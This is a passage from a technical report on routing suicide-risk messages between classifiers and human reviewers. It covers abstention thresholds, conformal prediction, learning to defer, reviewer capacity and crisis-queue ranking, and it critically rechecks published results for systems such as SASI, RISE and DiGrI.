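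The band for review therefore depends on the costs and the reviewer's skill, not on the word "moderate". With a perfect reviewer, both of the earlier "moderate" messages, with 5% and 45% chances of high risk, should go to review. With the fallible reviewer, the 5% message should still go to review, but a counsellor should write to the author of the 45% message straight away.

The range of scores referred to a human reviewer should widen when the response to an alert can do more harm. If an alert sends the police and a false alarm is given a harm weight of 25, the same fallible reviewer should see every message scored between about 4% and 51%. The message scored at 45% would then go to a person before anyone sent an officer.

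Delay narrows the band. If waiting for the reviewer adds 10 units of harm for each real case, the band for the counsellor's message shrinks from 1.7–11% to about 2.0–7.7%. A service whose reviewers take hours should therefore send more messages directly to a counsellor than one whose reviewers take a minute.

These limits are reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) criticizes Chow's rule for requiring exact probabilities, which are unavailable in practice. The paper describes an alternative that doesn't need them, which tries pairs of score cutoffs on a set of labelled cases and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. Some versions also cap the share of cases on which the system may abstain, which suits a service with a fixed number of reviewers. With either method, the developer needs many labelled messages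 near the lower limit, because 1,000 messages with a 1.7% chance of being cases contain only about 17 cases.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Most research on abstention doesn't assign costs. It reports coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives a label, and selective risk, the share of those labels that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines them for *C* correct and *E* wrong answers to *N* questions:

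coverage = (*C* + *E*) ÷ *N*

selective risk = *E* ÷ (*C* + *E*)

Coverage and selective risk each mean little without the other. A system that always abstains makes no errors, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined because there are no classified cases to divide by.

To plot a risk–coverage curve, a tester sorts the cases from most to least confident, keeps a fraction of them (the coverage) and computes the error rate among those kept, then repeats this for other fractions. If the confidence measure is useful, the error rate falls as the system keeps fewer cases. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Its new measure of uncertainty did best when the system kept 50% to 60% of its answers, and lost its lead near full coverage. Buyers should therefore compare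 products at the coverage they plan to use, because the product with the lowest area under the whole curve may not have the lowest error rate at that coverage.

Even with a good curve, a developer still has to choose the cutoff. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues that, for safe use, a developer must control the error rate among the accepted answers as well as rank answers by uncertainty.

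### How SASI abstains

Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur (2022), in *A Risk-Averse Mechanism for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media*, applied abstention, or declining to classify uncertain cases, to suicide risk assessment. Their classifier, SASI, assigns Reddit users to the five risk levels defined by Gaur and colleagues, from Supportive to Attempt. BERT, a language model, converts each post into numbers. A second network reads a user's posts in order, weights them by relevance and produces a probability for each level.

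SASI also produces a number between 0 and 1, *g*, called its selection function. If *g* reaches a threshold, SASI gives no label. The researchers set the threshold after training to get the coverage they want. For 85% coverage, they choose the value that leaves out the 15% of users with the highest *g*.

The network learns *g* from a penalty called gambler's loss:

penalty = −ln(*r* × probability given to the true level + *g*)

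Like a gambler, the network divides a stake of 1 among the five levels and can hold some back as a reserve, *g*. The payout for a correct bet is *r*. The table compares the penalties for a bold and a cautious bet when *r* is 2, with lower penalties being better.

| Bet | On Ideation | On Behavior | Held back | Penalty if Ideation is true | Penalty if Behavior is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.34 | 0.51 |
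| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.22 |

Holding back helps when the favoured level is wrong and hurts when it is right. If only these two levels are possible, the bold bet is better on average when the probability of Ideation is above about 65%. Over many examples, the network learns to hold back on the kinds of users it tends to misclassify, and a higher payout makes it hold back less.

The penalty does not depend on how far a wrong bet is from the true level. If the true level is Attempt, the penalty is the same whether the network puts the rest of its stake on Supportive or on Behavior. Sawhney and colleagues propose adding the order of the levels in future work. The penalty also does not weigh a miss more heavily than a false alarm, so the *g* that SASI learns reflects the chance of an error and not the harm it would do.

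The researchers account for harm after classification, through the order in which people review users. In their example, users rated Attempt or Behavior have high priority, those rated Ideation or Indicator moderate, and those rated Supportive low. Users without a label join the high-priority group. This is a sensible default for the split output, because someone who may need urgent help doesn't wait behind people with a confident moderate rating. It also moves up users left unlabeled only because SASI couldn't separate Supportive from Indicator, so the high-priority group will include some people in no danger.

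### Checking the 83% claim

The abstract of the SASI paper says that the system can "refrain from 83% of incorrect predictions". The figure means that, of the users SASI left unlabelled, it would have rated 83% wrongly, a measure the researchers call fail-safe rejects. The abstract's wording suggests instead that SASI avoided 83 of every 100 errors it would have made.

Their other measure, robustness, is the share of users who get either the correct label or no label. It was 48% when SASI labelled everyone and 61% at 85% coverage. These figures are enough to work out how many errors SASI avoided:

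- Users without a label: 100% − 85% = 15%
- Users without a label whom SASI would have rated wrongly: 0.83 × 15% = 12.5% of all users
- Users whom SASI rates wrongly when it labels everyone: 100% − 48% = 52%
- Share of all errors that SASI avoided: 12.5 ÷ 52 = 24%
- Users who still get a wrong label: 100% − 61% = 39%

SASI avoided about a quarter of its errors, not 83%. It gave the wrong level to 39 in 85 (46%) of the users it labeled, compared with 52% without abstention.

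The 83% is still useful to whoever runs the review team. It means that the software would have misclassified five out of six of the users it referred, compared with about one in two if users had been referred at random.

The paper's F-score of 0.67 at 85% coverage makes the remaining errors easy to overlook. An ordinary F1 score for several levels counts each wrong label twice, as a miss for the true level and as a false alarm for the level the system chose. Following Gaur's earlier work, Sawhney and colleagues count a label that is too low only as a miss, and one that is too high only as a false alarm. A system that labels 48% of users correctly then scores 2 × 48 ÷ (2 × 48 + 52), or 0.65, close to the 0.66 they report for SASI at full coverage. Their recall was also lower than their precision, so under these definitions more of the wrong labels were too low than too high.

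The results at 50% coverage don't add up in the same way. Fail-safe rejects of 65% imply that SASI avoided errors for 32.5% of users, which would leave about 20% with a wrong label. The robustness figure of 73% implies that 27% had a wrong label. Each figure is the median of ten runs, and medians from different runs needn't be consistent, but the gap is too large for that row to be reliable.

### Later systems

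Soun, Neerkaje and colleagues (2024), in *RISE*, describe a successor that can decide before reading all of a user's posts. After each post, RISE measures its uncertainty. If it is confident enough, it gives a label and stops reading. If it is still uncertain after the last post, it abstains. The researchers calculate that it needs seven to ten posts on average and could identify risk 30 to 40 days earlier than a system that reads every post.

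Stopping early is safer after a high rating than after a low one. Someone whose first seven posts are calm may write the eighth in a crisis, after RISE has stopped reading. A live service could use early high ratings and keep reading after low ones.

In *DiGrI*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace SASI's single threshold with ten conventional classifiers that together choose which users to refer. They also reran SASI and called its published results "not repeatable". The table applies the same arithmetic to all these results at 85% coverage.

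| System | Wrong if it labels everyone | Share of errors avoided | Users who still get a wrong label | Wrong among labelled users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASI, original | 52% | 24% | 39% | 46% |
| SASI, rerun by Naseem and colleagues | 57% | 20% | 49% | 58% |
| RISE | 39% | 32% | 33% | 39% |
| DiGrI | 75% | 20% | 64% | 75% |

Only the original SASI results show a clear benefit for the users who get a label. In the other three rows, a labelled user is about as likely to get a wrong label as when the system labels everyone. If the reported rejects were right, RISE's error rate among labelled users should have fallen to about 31%. RISE's threshold also controls when it stops reading, so changing the coverage can change the labels. This may explain part of the discrepancy.

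Soun and colleagues repeat the misreading of the metric in their abstract, where they claim that RISE abstains from 84% of incorrect predictions. Their test set was also small, at 10% of 500 users, so at 85% coverage RISE declined to label seven or eight people. With the same split and coverage, that number falls to about three on their other dataset of 185 users.

DiGrI's near-perfect reject score is easier to get than it looks, because at full coverage the system classified only 25% of users correctly. Even if it picked users to refer at random, it would have misclassified 75% of them. Labelling everyone "Ideation", the most common level, would be right for 34% of users. DiGrI's accuracy also doesn't fit its reported F-score of 0.65, because under the paper's definitions 25% accuracy gives about 0.40. The paper also reports a perfect reject score at 100% coverage, where the system refers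 nobody and calculating the score would require dividing by zero.

Abstention may still work for suicide risk, but a buyer should ask for three numbers at the planned coverage: the share of users the system refers, the error rate among those it labels, and how many of those errors are high-risk users labeled low-risk.

### Giving a set of levels

Instead of choosing between one label and none, a system can list every level that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists with a guarantee. The usual version has three steps:

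1. Run the classifier on labelled messages that it hasn't seen, and for each one record 1 minus the probability it gave to the true level.
2. Sort these numbers and find a cutoff. With 99 messages and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest number, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.
3. For a new message, list every level for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the cutoff.

If new messages come from the same population as the labelled ones, at least 90% of the lists will contain the true level on average. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce long lists. Papers on the method call this share "coverage", a term also used for the share of cases that get a label, so "hit rate" is clearer.

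If the cutoff is 0.70, the list includes every level with a probability of at least 0.30. The concentrated output (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) then gives {moderate}, and the split output (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) gives {low, high}.

Researchers disagree about whether a list can have gaps. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) argues that a list over ordered levels should contain only neighbours, and gives {child, senior} as an unreasonable list of age groups. By that standard, the split output {low, high} should be {low, moderate, high}. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024) offers methods for both kinds of list. Filling the gap can't lower the hit rate, since it only adds a level. But a reviewer learns more from {low, high}, because it shows that the message fits two very different readings and that they need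 to find out which is right.

A service could act on a message without review when every risk level on its list leads to the same response, and refer it to a reviewer otherwise. If low and moderate both lead to a helpline link but high does not, the service would refer a message listed as {moderate, high} but not one listed as {low, moderate}.

The ordinary guarantee counts all failures as equal, but listing {low, moderate} for someone at high risk is much worse than listing {moderate, high} for someone at low risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Ordinal Classification* (2024) replaces the simple count with a loss that can give some levels more weight, though someone still has to choose the weights. The developer sets a limit on the average loss, and the method makes the lists long enough to stay within it.

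A reviewer could also misread the 90% guarantee, which applies to all the lists together and not to the one-level lists separately. With the same cutoff, an output of (0.29, 0.42, 0.29) gives {moderate} alone, although the classifier assigns high risk a 29% probability. Suppose that out of 1,000 lists, 600 have several levels and all contain the true one, while 100 of the 400 one-level lists are wrong. The overall hit rate is 90%, but a quarter of the one-level lists are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes this distinction and controls the error rate among accepted answers instead.

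### Certified thresholds

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, also limits the error rate among accepted answers. The system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers to a person. The developer sets the highest acceptable error rate, tests the system on labelled questions and looks for a threshold that keeps errors within that limit with 95% confidence.

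A low error rate in the test is not enough, because it could be luck. If the true error rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in 28 accepted answers is 0.90 to the 28th power, or 5.2%, and in 29 answers it is 4.7%. To keep the chance of passing by luck below the permitted 5%, a developer who chooses one threshold in advance needs at least 29 correct answers in a row to certify an error rate below 10%. Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely. With 20 candidates, Shen's method divides the permitted 5% by 20, so the developer needs 57 correct answers in a row, or 597 to certify an error rate below 1%.

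Shen tested 11 small language models on science questions and on questions about common misconceptions, using 200 labelled questions from each test to set the threshold. Of the 22 combinations of model and test, the method found a safe threshold for three when the error limit was 20%, and for none when it was 10%. When the method finds no safe threshold, it sends every question to a person.

In one example from the study, a model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence and stated 90% confidence. Calibration lowered that to 69.6%, just under the certified threshold of 70.2%, so the system deferred, as intended.

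Calibration can't fix a model whose confidence is unrelated to its errors. Shen proves that calibration leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial systems, and the questions were not about mental health. Larger models might qualify more often because they make fewer errors. But *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which tested language models on medical multiple-choice questions, found that neither greater size nor training to follow instructions consistently improved their decisions about when to abstain. Asking the models to reason step by step sometimes increased their uncertainty without making abstention safer.

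### Sending the middle to another model

Some systems send uncertain cases to other software instead of a person. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, use BERT to sort posts into suicidal and non-suicidal. BERT's label is final for about 68% of the Reddit posts. Long posts and those with mid-range probabilities go to a second stage, which classifies them by vote, either among a language model's answers under three different sets of instructions or among a group of simpler classifiers.

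The instructions for one of the voters set a very wide middle range, from 0.005 to 0.995. Under Chow's rule, those limits make sense if getting a second opinion is only 1/200 as bad as making an error. That may be true of a quick call to another model, but hardly of a human review. The limits are also symmetrical, which makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

Song and colleagues report F1 scores of about 98% on Reddit posts and 99.7% on posts that express suicidal thoughts indirectly. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well the system would handle uncertain messages in a real service. The researchers labelled the Reddit posts by forum, treating all SuicideWatch posts as suicidal and all posts from a forum for teenagers as non-suicidal. A classifier can therefore score well by learning how the two forums differ. On the Reddit posts that BERT passed to the language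 model, the language model's votes scored 96.6%, slightly worse than the 97.2% BERT would have scored on its own. The simpler classifiers reached 97.4%.

A language model wrote all 1,605 indirect posts, and all of them count as suicidal, so a program that labels everything suicidal would score 100% on this set. The researchers also sent all of the posts to the second stage, so the test skips the step most likely to fail, which is BERT's decision about which posts to refer. BERT alone missed about 185 of them, and in real use it might have confidently dismissed some of those, so the second stage would never have seen them.

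Agreement in the second stage is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the three voters are the same model with different instructions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied groups of language models that discuss medical questions over several rounds until they agree. The strength of their final agreement was no better than chance at distinguishing right conclusions from wrong ones. The record of how they reached agreement was a better indicator, and the researchers used it to decide when the group should abstain.

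A second model can still reduce reviewers' work if it can also abstain. A service could use it to classify the posts on which its confidence is high and refer the rest to a person. Song and colleagues say their system is not intended for clinical use without human oversight, and they propose future studies with human reviewers.

### Where abstention fails

Abstention does not catch confident errors. If a classifier gives a high-risk user a low rating with high confidence, no uncertainty threshold will send that user to a reviewer. Sawhney and colleagues concede that SASI can make this error, and Soun and colleagues call it a current limitation of RISE. The random checks of unflagged messages described earlier are one way to find such errors.

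Confident errors are more likely when language changes, because a classifier doesn't necessarily become uncertain when it encounters new slang. If teenagers start using a harmless word to mean self-harm, the classifier may keep treating the word as harmless, as confidently as before. The guarantees hold only if new messages resemble the labelled ones. Shen took thresholds that had kept five models within the 20% limit on science questions and applied them to the questions about misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* claims no guarantee for its own thresholds under such a change. A company would need to retest its thresholds on recent messages.

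Abstention can also widen the gap between groups of users. The table gives invented results for 900 messages in a common dialect and 100 in a rare one.

| | Common dialect | Rare dialect | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct if the system labels everything | 810 of 900 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Correct among confident labels | 700 of 720 (97%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 720 of 755 (95%) |

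Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 95%, while accuracy for the rare dialect falls from 70% to 57%. The classifier's correct answers in that dialect are mostly low-confidence, so abstention removes a larger share of them than of the errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports this pattern in real classifiers, where it is easy to overlook because average accuracy improves. The problem was smaller for models that were equally accurate for all groups before abstaining.

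In the invented example, the system also abstains on 65% of the messages in the rare dialect and 20% of the others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so deferring to people does not affect all groups equally. If users whose messages the system abstains on go to the top of the queue, as with SASI, strangers will read the conversations of rare-dialect speakers more than three times as often as those of other users. These speakers may get more help or more unwanted police visits, depending on what the reviewers do.

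An average guarantee can hide the same kind of failure for a single risk level. If 20 of 1,000 messages are high risk, a method can reach a 90% hit rate even if its lists omit "high" for all 20. *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging* (2022) shows a milder version in software that graded narrowing of the spinal canal from scans. Three conformal methods reached the promised hit rate across 6,093 gradings. But the hit rate was lower for mild and moderate narrowing than for none or severe, even though the lists for mild and moderate were longer. It was also lower in the parts of the spine where severe narrowing was most common.

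A limit on the error rate has the same weakness. At a base rate of 0.15%, a program that labels everyone as safe would meet a 1% limit while missing every case.

The developer can fix this by setting a separate target for high-risk messages and calibrating the lists on those messages alone. A 90% hit rate requires at least nine high-risk messages, because with fewer the method can guarantee that rate only by putting "high" on every list. At a base rate of 0.15%, clinicians would have to assess about 6,000 randomly sampled users to find nine cases, and a cutoff based on nine people would still be very imprecise.

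## Which cases people should review, and whether they judge better

Referring a case to a person makes sense only if that person judges it better than the software, has information the software lacks, or can do something the software can't. A tired moderator who reads the same transcript and has no authority to contact anyone meets none of these conditions. Sending cases to a reviewer who misses one real case in five can do more harm than sending an alert immediately.

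### How well clinicians predict suicide attempts

Between 2019 and 2023, 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system used a structured interview to assess 89,957 patients, then rated each patient's suicide risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes how Kate Bentley and colleagues compared those ratings with later emergency visits for suicide attempts. Bentley's team also trained machine learning models on the 87 items clinicians had recorded during the assessments.

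| Where the assessment took place | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' rating | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient stay | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

AUC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who attempted suicide and one who didn't, in which clinicians rated the first patient as higher risk, counting each tie as half. Ties are common with only four risk levels, so an AUC of 0.60 could mean that out of 100 pairs, clinicians ranked 40 correctly, rated both patients the same in 40, and ranked 20 incorrectly. Guessing would give about 0.50, so clinicians in emergency departments, where attempts were most common, did only a little better than chance.

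The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. They used a four-level form, so a clinician who could tell two moderate-risk patients apart had no way to record the difference, while a model can give every patient a different score. Clinicians also act on their ratings. If a high rating leads to treatment that prevents an attempt, the rating counts as a mistake, whereas the models learned from outcomes after any treatment.

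Still, other research gives similar or worse results. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, which found that clinicians identified 31% of the people who later harmed themselves and correctly cleared 85% of the others. The odds of self-harm among people the clinicians flagged were therefore roughly twice the odds in the whole group (0.31 ÷ 0.15). In *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, clinicians' assessments using an 18-point checklist had an AUC of 0.53 at 90 days for events of moderate or high risk, compared with 0.79 for a model that used patients' records.

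### A transcript instead of a patient

The Mass General models depended on clinicians to interview the patients and write down the answers. The models then combined those answers better than the clinicians did in their overall ratings. Other studies suggest that much of a person's contribution comes from asking questions. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) found that face-to-face C-SSRS screening and a model based on health records predicted suicide attempts better together than either did alone, across 120,398 adult patient encounters. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, a study of 1,818 emergency patients, a short questionnaire that patients filled in themselves significantly improved the predictions.

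The clinicians in these studies met the patient, while a platform reviewer reads a transcript and usually can't ask questions. The reviewer then gives an overall rating, which is the part of the job that the Mass General clinicians did worse than software.

The reviewer's task may be easier in another respect, because she rates a text rather than forecasting an attempt. A panel of clinicians can set the correct rating, so a single clinician is wrong only when she disagrees with the panel. An AUC of 0.60 for predicting attempts doesn't measure how often she would disagree.

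Software can also do this task fairly well. Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, tested a classifier on 337 chats from a German crisis helpline for young people. It sorted 79% of them correctly into no suicidality, suicidal ideation and more advanced suicidal engagement, as measured by C-SSRS scores. A reviewer reading the same chats can correct the software in about one in five of them, but can also introduce errors in the rest.

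People may be better than language models at recognising when they don't yet know enough. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), language models and three clinicians read medical conversations in stages and chose when to commit to an urgency rating, and the clinicians tended to wait longer. On the 50 simulated conversations they rated, the clinicians agreed almost perfectly with the reference ratings, while the best model's weighted kappa was 0.295. The conversations were about general medical triage, so the gap may be smaller for suicide risk. Recognising that a transcript is insufficient also helps little unless someone can get more information by reading the user's earlier messages or asking the user a question.

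The reviewer also needs to be able to act. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer based on company policies from early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote that they knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with human support. Some companies sent cases to human reviewers, but a correct rating helps the user only if someone acts on it. OpenAI and Meta now have reviewers check cases before a notice is sent, so sending a notice is one possible action. Another is a warm handoff, in which a worker personally connects someone with the next service. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

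### Handing over the cases where people do better

Under Chow's rule, software refers a case to a human reviewer when its confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this ignores the reviewer's weaknesses. In their example, software that detects melanoma is often wrong about a type without pigment, so it refers those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the software should classify those cases itself despite its low confidence.

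An alternative, learning to defer, trains the software to reduce the whole system's errors, including both the software's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over. If the person is equally accurate on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to the older approach with a suitable penalty for each referral.

The invented figures in the table show how the two rules can choose different cases. There are 100 messages of each kind, and the reviewer has time to review 200.

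| Kind of message | Software is right | Reviewer is right | Referred because the software is least sure | Referred because the reviewer improves most on the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, with no other context | 55% | 55% | Yes | No |
| In slang the reviewer doesn't know | 65% | 50% | Yes | No |
| In a dialect the reviewer speaks | 75% | 95% | No | Yes |
| Clear only from earlier messages, which the reviewer can open | 80% | 95% | No | Yes |

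Without review, the software gets 275 of the 400 messages right. Referring the messages with the least certain predictions lowers the total to 260, because the reviewer adds nothing on the vague messages and does worse than the software on the slang. Referring the other two kinds raises it to 310. The student's message about being worn out belongs in the first row, and rereading it won't show what she meant.

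This example counts all errors equally. A service that gives more weight to misses should compare the two decisions by expected harm instead of accuracy.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system. They add one more output, "hand over", to the classifier's usual list of labels. For each training example, the penalty is:

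−ln(probability of the true label) − ln(probability of "hand over")

The second term applies only if the person labelled that example correctly. With enough data, the output for each label becomes proportional to the chance that the label is true, and the output for "hand over" becomes proportional to the chance that the person is right. For the dialect messages, the system's preferred label gets 0.75 ÷ 1.95, or 0.38, and "hand over" gets 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or 0.49, so the system refers them. For the slang messages, the figures are 0.43 and 0.33, so the system keeps them.

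Mozannar and Sontag trained a system to either classify a tweet or refer it to an expert, using 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They simulated an expert who made more mistakes on tweets in African-American English. The classifier alone was right about 89.5% of the time, and the combined system 92.9%. A simpler method reached 92.4% by separately estimating the classifier's and the expert's chances of being right and comparing them. So a company may not need Mozannar and Sontag's training method, but it does need to know which cases its reviewers judge accurately.

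Combining a classifier with a fair reviewer can still produce an unfair system. In the same experiment, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets. The gap in false-alarm rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for an expert simulated to be equally accurate on both groups, and 0.449 when the researchers combined the two using the simpler method. A company therefore has to measure false alarms for each group after review, even if it has tested the software and the reviewers separately.

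Neither paper tested real reviewers on mental-health messages. To find out where its own reviewers do better than the software, a company could have them rate a random sample of messages that a panel of clinicians also rates. The sample should include messages the software would normally handle without referring them to a person, because otherwise the company won't learn how reviewers would have judged those messages.

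### The number of reviewers

Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, the figure in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and 0.15% of them have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in October 2025. That makes 1.8 million people a week. Assume each review takes ten minutes and a reviewer spends 30 hours a week on reviews. The second and third rows use the hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

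| What people review each week | People reviewed | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every true case and no false alarms | 1.8 million | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| Every flag | 13.6 million | 2.27 million | 76,000 |
| Every flag for one minute, then true cases for ten | 13.6 million, then 1.6 million | 497,000 | 17,000 |

All of these inputs are uncertain. The 0.15% may have changed in the past year, and the ten minutes and 30 hours are guesses. Months of conversation can take far longer than ten minutes to read. The third row also assumes nobody makes a mistake in the one-minute look. The totals leave out supervisors and trainers.

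Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is four million posts per reviewer a month, so software had to decide what to do with almost all of them. If OpenAI had 1,000 reviewers for suicide risk, they could spend ten minutes on each of 180,000 people a week, or one in 76 of those the hypothetical classifier flags.

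With so few places, a fixed band of scores is a poor way to choose cases. Lykouris and Weng explain that the numbers of borderline posts and of reviewers on duty change over time, so a fixed band can overload reviewers at some hours and leave them idle at others. Borderline posts also aren't always the best ones to review. If one kind of post varies widely in harm and another is always mildly doubtful, a reviewer may prevent more harm by looking at the first kind, even if its average score is further from the threshold. Lykouris and Weng refer a post only when the harm a review could avoid outweighs the delay it would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

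In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derive a referral threshold that changes with the backlog. Suppose reviewers finish one case every ten minutes and each waiting case does 0.1 units of harm in that time. If *b* cases are already waiting, referring another adds 0.1 × (*b* + 1) units. Suppose also that a review counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong label as 20. If the software is right about a certain kind of message 90% of the time, letting it label one does 2 units of expected harm, so referral is worthwhile only while fewer than nine cases are waiting. At 70% accuracy, the expected harm is 6 units and the limit is 49 cases. The real limits are lower because an extra case also delays people who arrive later.

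The method from Saketos and colleagues doesn't require advance knowledge of the software's accuracy. It starts with pessimistic estimates, which lead to more referrals, and updates them as reviews come back. With optimistic estimates, the system could keep most cases and never get the reviews needed to correct them. However, Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, and they tested the method on maths problems and medical questions.

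Reviewers' accuracy also depends on who they are and how long they have been working. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a way to learn each reviewer's strengths on the job, within workload limits. Someone who reads about suicide for six hours could well judge the last case worse than the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for fatigue by letting a reviewer's expected accuracy change as they handle more cases in a day. It also sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for people to handle.

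If a crisis service raises its threshold for human review as the backlog grows, an uncertain case is least likely to be reviewed at the busiest times, which may be when the most people are in danger. The company should schedule enough staff for those hours and record how high the threshold went.

### Moderators, counsellors and clinicians

Content moderators are probably the easiest reviewers to hire in large numbers, but they usually decide whether a post breaks a rule. Shing's crowd workers, who also had no clinical qualifications, often overestimated the risk of moderate-risk users. Moderators might do better with better training, but without it they may add little to a classifier that makes the same mistake.

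Crisis counsellors know how to talk to someone in distress, so a company could have them handle most flags and keep a clinician on call for the difficult ones. It could model this on Crisis Text Line, an American charity that answers text messages from people in crisis. The charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, said in an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020) that its volunteers passed a background check and completed about 30 hours of training. Paid supervisors with a master's degree in a relevant field watched every conversation.

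There aren't enough counsellors to spare, though. Crisis Text Line's press release for Volunteer Appreciation Month (2026) says that its volunteers supported more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025, fewer in a year than the 1.8 million people in the ChatGPT example in one week. Another Crisis Text Line release from 2026 puts the number of trained volunteers at 125,000. That is about 12 conversations each in 2025, so many of them are presumably no longer active. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* describes text counsellors as being in short supply and at risk of burnout. It also notes that guidelines call for at least three questions about suicide risk, but that services vary greatly in how consistently they ask them. Hiring more counsellors therefore doesn't guarantee that one will ask the student whether she is thinking about suicide.

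Licensed clinicians are scarcer still. According to *Between Help and Harm*, nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. A country of 50 million with one per 100,000 would have 500 psychiatrists. If ten million people there used a chatbot and 0.15% of them needed a ten-minute review each week, each psychiatrist would spend five hours a week on reviews. Psychologists and nurses could share the work, but it would still take time that clinicians would otherwise spend with patients.

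A company could test whether the extra qualifications matter by giving moderators, counsellors and clinicians the same few hundred flags, comparing their ratings with a panel's, and recording how long each group takes. If counsellors do as well as clinicians on all but a few kinds of message, clinicians need to review only those kinds.

### Who goes first in the queue

Crisis Text Line uses software to decide who gets help first. When the service began in 2013, it moved texters to the front of the queue if their first messages contained any of 50 words. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains that this produced false alarms, for example when people wrote that they were not suicidal, and missed people who described danger in other words. The charity then trained a model on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had later rated as high risk. In a test on more than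 45,000 new conversations, the model reduced false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that a later version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. These are the charity's own figures, and they compare the model with counsellors' ratings, not with what later happened to the texters.

A wrong rating does less damage in this queue than in a system that refers only some cases, such as a chatbot, where a user with a low score may never reach a person. Texters with low scores still wait for a counsellor, who can correct the mistake.

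Suppose one counsellor has 12 people waiting, each conversation takes 20 minutes, and the person at highest risk arrived last. If the counsellor takes people in order of arrival, that person waits 220 minutes. If the software moves them to the front, they don't wait at all, and each of the other 11 waits 20 minutes longer. Ranking by risk shifts the waiting to other people without reducing the total, so the queue also needs a maximum wait. Without one, a moderate-risk texter on a busy night could keep slipping behind new arrivals with higher scores.

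Ranking helps most during a surge. Crisis Text Line's volume rose fourfold in the two days after an American election, but high-risk texters waited an average of only 39 seconds, according to an interview in Caring Magazine.

### While a case waits

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that meets all three conditions for review. Cerebral, an American telehealth company, used software to find crisis messages from patients to their clinicians. Each alert gave a crisis specialist the message and a link to the patient's medical record, and the specialist could contact the patient. People also reviewed messages the software didn't flag, as part of their usual work.

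In October 2022, the daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's assessment was 8 to 13 minutes. Before the software, response times averaged more than nine hours. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the study compared an average with later medians, had no control group, and included the company as a participant in the research. Almost all of the remaining wait came before the alert appeared. Specialists then responded within about a minute, probably because there were so few alerts (about 25 a day, based on the reported error rates).

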